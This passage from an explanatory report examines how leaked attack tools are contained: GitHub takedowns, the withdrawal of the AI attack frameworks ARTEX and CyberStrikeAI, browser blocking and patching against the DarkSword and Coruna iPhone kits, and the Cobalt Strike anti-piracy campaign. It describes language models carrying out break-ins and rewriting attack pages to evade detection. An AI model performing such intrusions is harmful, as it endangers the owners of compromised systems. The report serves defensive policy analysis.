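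Copyright owners can get code removed on a much larger scale. The source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked in spring 2026. Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project pages with their files) (PiunikaWeb, 2026). At least one of those repositories contained none of the leaked code.

The maker of a leaked exploit kit can't easily do the same. A surveillance vendor would have to identify itself as the kit's owner, which an intelligence agency would be even less willing to do. Copyright may also be a weak basis for removing exploits that a model wrote, because US law generally protects only work with a human author.

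### When developers withdraw AI attack tools

A developer may achieve little by withdrawing its own code, as two recent cases show. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are testing tools that let a language model carry out much of a break-in by itself, and criminals have used both. They are not exploits, but people can copy them just as easily.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the free version on 26 November because attackers were using it. ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed the code from GitHub and warned users to question the safety of copies elsewhere. By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, which are copies under their own accounts. Independent forks were still available four days later, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook now offers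 a closed version to verified companies only, so the withdrawal may also have suited its business.

It is too early to tell whether fewer attackers will use CyberStrikeAI as a result. The developer of ARTEX removed that tool from GitHub earlier, on 8 October. Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages on the open internet between 1 June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Someone posted an English translation on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and by late November the translation had more than 6,900 forks.

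The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but it may not have caused the increase. In August, fewer than ten new control pages appeared each week. Unless June and July were much busier, most of the 831 pages that predate the removal must have appeared in the five weeks or so before it, so ARTEX was already growing fast. Security companies had also linked it to state-backed attacks by then, and that publicity may have attracted users whatever the developer did. The totals include pages run by researchers and authorised testers, and they count a page twice if it moves to a new address.

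Governments have since concentrated on defence. On 1 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in other countries issued guidance on resisting attacks with tools like ARTEX (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

### Blocking websites and detecting attacks

Coruna and DarkSword both attack through a web page, so they fail if the browser refuses to load it. Google Threat Intelligence Group added DarkSword's delivery addresses to Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, which browsers can check before opening a page. It also worked with Ukraine's national response team on the hacked Ukrainian websites. According to Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*, the iPhone's Safari browser blocks the known addresses by default.

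Blocking protects people who haven't updated their phones, and it can start within hours. But a new address works until someone reports it. The MoldyRoost operation went through about 18 advertising domains a week. Censys found that many DarkSword servers stayed up for only days, and it could take days to label new ones, so some blocks probably start after the attacker has switched servers. Attackers using ARTEX replaced blocked addresses even faster, sometimes within minutes.

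Defenders can avoid some of this chase by searching for the kit itself. Attackers kept moving one DarkSword control page to new servers without changing it, so Censys could search for the page and find servers that its usual label had missed. Such a search fails if attackers change the page, which a language model can do for them in seconds. Detection rules based on what an attack does to a device should last longer, because attackers have to change the attack itself to avoid them.

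A public leak can help defenders write those rules. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) called the DarkSword leak a rare opportunity to study the full source code of a kit that normally only governments and spyware vendors have.

The owner of stolen tools can do this work even sooner because it already has the code. In December 2020 FireEye, a US security company, announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. The same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly detection rules, and a list of 16 known flaws to patch first. FireEye did not know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them.

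FireEye said that none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit and that it had seen no sign of anyone using them. Investigators have not publicly traced a major attack to them since. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the countermeasures worked. The thieves never published the tools, so ordinary criminals couldn't try them. The US government later blamed the wider spying campaign that included the theft on Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had its own hacking tools.

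FireEye gave defenders much more help than the NSA gave the public after losing EternalBlue. The comparison is a little unfair because a security company can admit to owning attack tools more easily than an intelligence agency can. A firm like the one Larch hired could follow FireEye's example with little effort. If the tester wrote a detection rule for her photo on the day she made it, the firm could publish the rule within minutes of discovering a theft.

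### Getting patches to the remaining phones

By the time DarkSword leaked, Apple had fixed all the flaws that both iPhone kits exploited, but many phones had not received the fixes. Some were too old for the newest software. Others could run iOS 26, but their owners had stayed on iOS 18, and Apple had withheld iOS 18 security updates from these phones since December. *iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) quotes the technology writer Jason Snell, who had complained about this at the time, and another user who had missed four updates.

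The table shows how protection reached different groups after researchers made Coruna public on 3 March.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom it protected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Apple updated iOS 15 and 16 | Phones too old for newer versions |
| 18 March | Google announced that it had blocked DarkSword's known sites | Users whose browsers check Google's list |
| 24 March | Apple released iOS 18.7.7 | Phones on iOS 18 that cannot run iOS 26 |
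| 26 March | CISA's deadline for fixing three Coruna flaws | US civilian federal agencies |
| 1 April | Apple extended iOS 18.7.7 to more phones | Phones still on iOS 18 that could run iOS 26 |

Phones on iOS 13 or 14 had to move to iOS 15 to get the March fixes. The last group in the table waited nine days after the reported leak, and Star Blizzard sent its emails during that time. These owners could have moved to iOS 26 sooner, since the DarkSword fixes first shipped in 2025, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026). But Apple knew from Google's reports that attackers were using the flaws, and it could have offered the same protection on iOS 18 before the kit became public.

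CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and civilian federal agencies have to fix each one by a deadline. It added the three Coruna flaws on 5 March and gave agencies 21 days. One of the three dated from 2021, so any agency that still had to patch it had gone years without the fix. Later in March, CISA also added flaws used by DarkSword, according to CyberScoop. The deadlines don't bind companies or the public, but other organisations can use the list to decide what to patch first.

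For everyone else, Apple relied on automatic updates and warnings. It sent phones on older versions of iOS 18 an extra alert about a critical update. On 2 April the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Apple security advisory (AV26-275)* (2026) also directed users to the wider release. Apple advised people who couldn't update to consider Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off some features to give attackers fewer ways in. Coruna skips phones in Lockdown Mode. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told CyberScoop in March that no one had yet seen spyware infect a phone in that mode. Few people are likely to accept the restrictions unless they expect to be targeted.

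The 1 April update probably did the most to reduce the risk from the leak. It could install itself on phones with automatic updates turned on, and it protected them against every copy of DarkSword, including those on servers that nobody had found. Up to a quarter of iPhones were still on iOS 18, so each day Apple waited left a great many phones exposed.

Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question. Apple could count how many phones installed iOS 18.7.7 each day, and Google could count how often Safe Browsing stopped someone from opening a DarkSword page. Neither count would show how many infections each measure prevented, since most phones would never have been exposed to the kit and some blocked visitors had already updated. All the steps in the table also came within three weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. Attackers were still using both kits in November,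 so enough vulnerable phones apparently remained to make the effort worthwhile.

### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

The longest public effort to contain a leaked attack tool concerns Cobalt Strike, the commercial testing tool whose customer numbers help investigators link attacks. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, the tool's maker Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, to cut off servers running pirated copies. The case rested partly on copyright, which Fortra could claim because it openly owns Cobalt Strike. The maker of Coruna would probably avoid making such a claim.

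Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. Led by Britain's National Crime Agency, they and their partners gave hosting companies in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the tool. By the end of the week, the companies had taken down 593 of them (86%).

In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 web domains. The average time between finding a server and getting it taken down was less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide.

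The 80% figure is the best evidence that containment can work, but Fortra did not publish the counts behind it. A count of copies seen in the wild depends on what investigators can find, so it would also fall if criminals hid their servers better. Some criminals may have moved to other attack tools, in which case the number of break-ins would have fallen by less than 80%. The police figure shows how many addresses went offline that week, but not how many criminals set up new servers the week after.

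Even so, two years of pressure probably made Cobalt Strike harder for attackers to use. An attacker who loses a server during a break-in may also lose access to the victim's network. Fortra and its partners also kept up the pressure, whereas ThreatBook and the developer of ARTEX removed their own pages and could do little about other people's. Few owners of a leaked exploit would have the money and legal standing to run such a campaign for years.

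Fortra could not simply switch off the pirated copies. *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the company had revoked every Cobalt Strike licence after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event", and had released a new version that rejects the old licences. Fortra had not explained what part AI played or what the attackers had reached. Paying customers had to wait for new licences, and the company hoped to have them working again by the end of the week. The revocation would probably not have stopped a pirated copy that no longer checks for a valid licence.

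Sanctions on brokers such as Operation Zero have a similar limit, since they do not affect code that customers already have.

### Do takedowns hurt defenders more than attackers?

Many security researchers object to removing exploit code from public sites. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argued that the 2021 ProxyLogon removal stopped defenders from studying the exploit and working out how to detect it, while attackers went on breaking into Exchange servers. A takedown can also draw attention to the code. People who hear about the removal learn that the exploit exists and probably works, and some save copies in case the next site removes it too.

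Supporters of takedowns reply that skilled attackers will always find a copy, but less skilled ones may give up. This matters most for a kit like DarkSword, which needs no expertise to run. Someone who can't get it from GitHub has to search less familiar sites. Copies there may be broken or rigged to harm whoever runs them, so ThreatBook's warning about unofficial copies of CyberStrikeAI applies to criminals too.

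There is very little evidence on how many people give up. The ARTEX figures suggest that interest in a tool can easily grow faster than a takedown can contain it, although ARTEX was already popular when its developer removed it, and a complete translation appeared the same day. A little-known exploit that GitHub removed within an hour might never spread. Researchers are least likely to hear about successful takedowns because there is no spread to study.

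Removing leaked code from GitHub hurts defenders less if they already have it. Google, iVerify and Lookout had analysed DarkSword before it reached GitHub, so its removal would have affected them little. Smaller companies and independent researchers would have been affected more. GitHub's usual restriction, requiring a login, is a reasonable compromise because researchers can still read the files, but an attack page can no longer load them directly from GitHub. The login requirement does little to stop a criminal who opens a free account and downloads everything.

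Removing copies makes the most sense in the first hours after a leak, when few people have them and many devices lack the patch. It makes less sense for an exploit that attackers are already using widely, as in 2021, and even less when they can have a model write a new exploit from the patch.

If hundreds of zero-day exploits leaked, maintainers would need to see the files to know which flaws to fix first, and taking the files down quickly could leave maintainers with less information than the attackers. Whoever lost the collection would have to send each maintainer the relevant exploit and a suggested patch that same day, which they could do only if they had kept a record of its contents.
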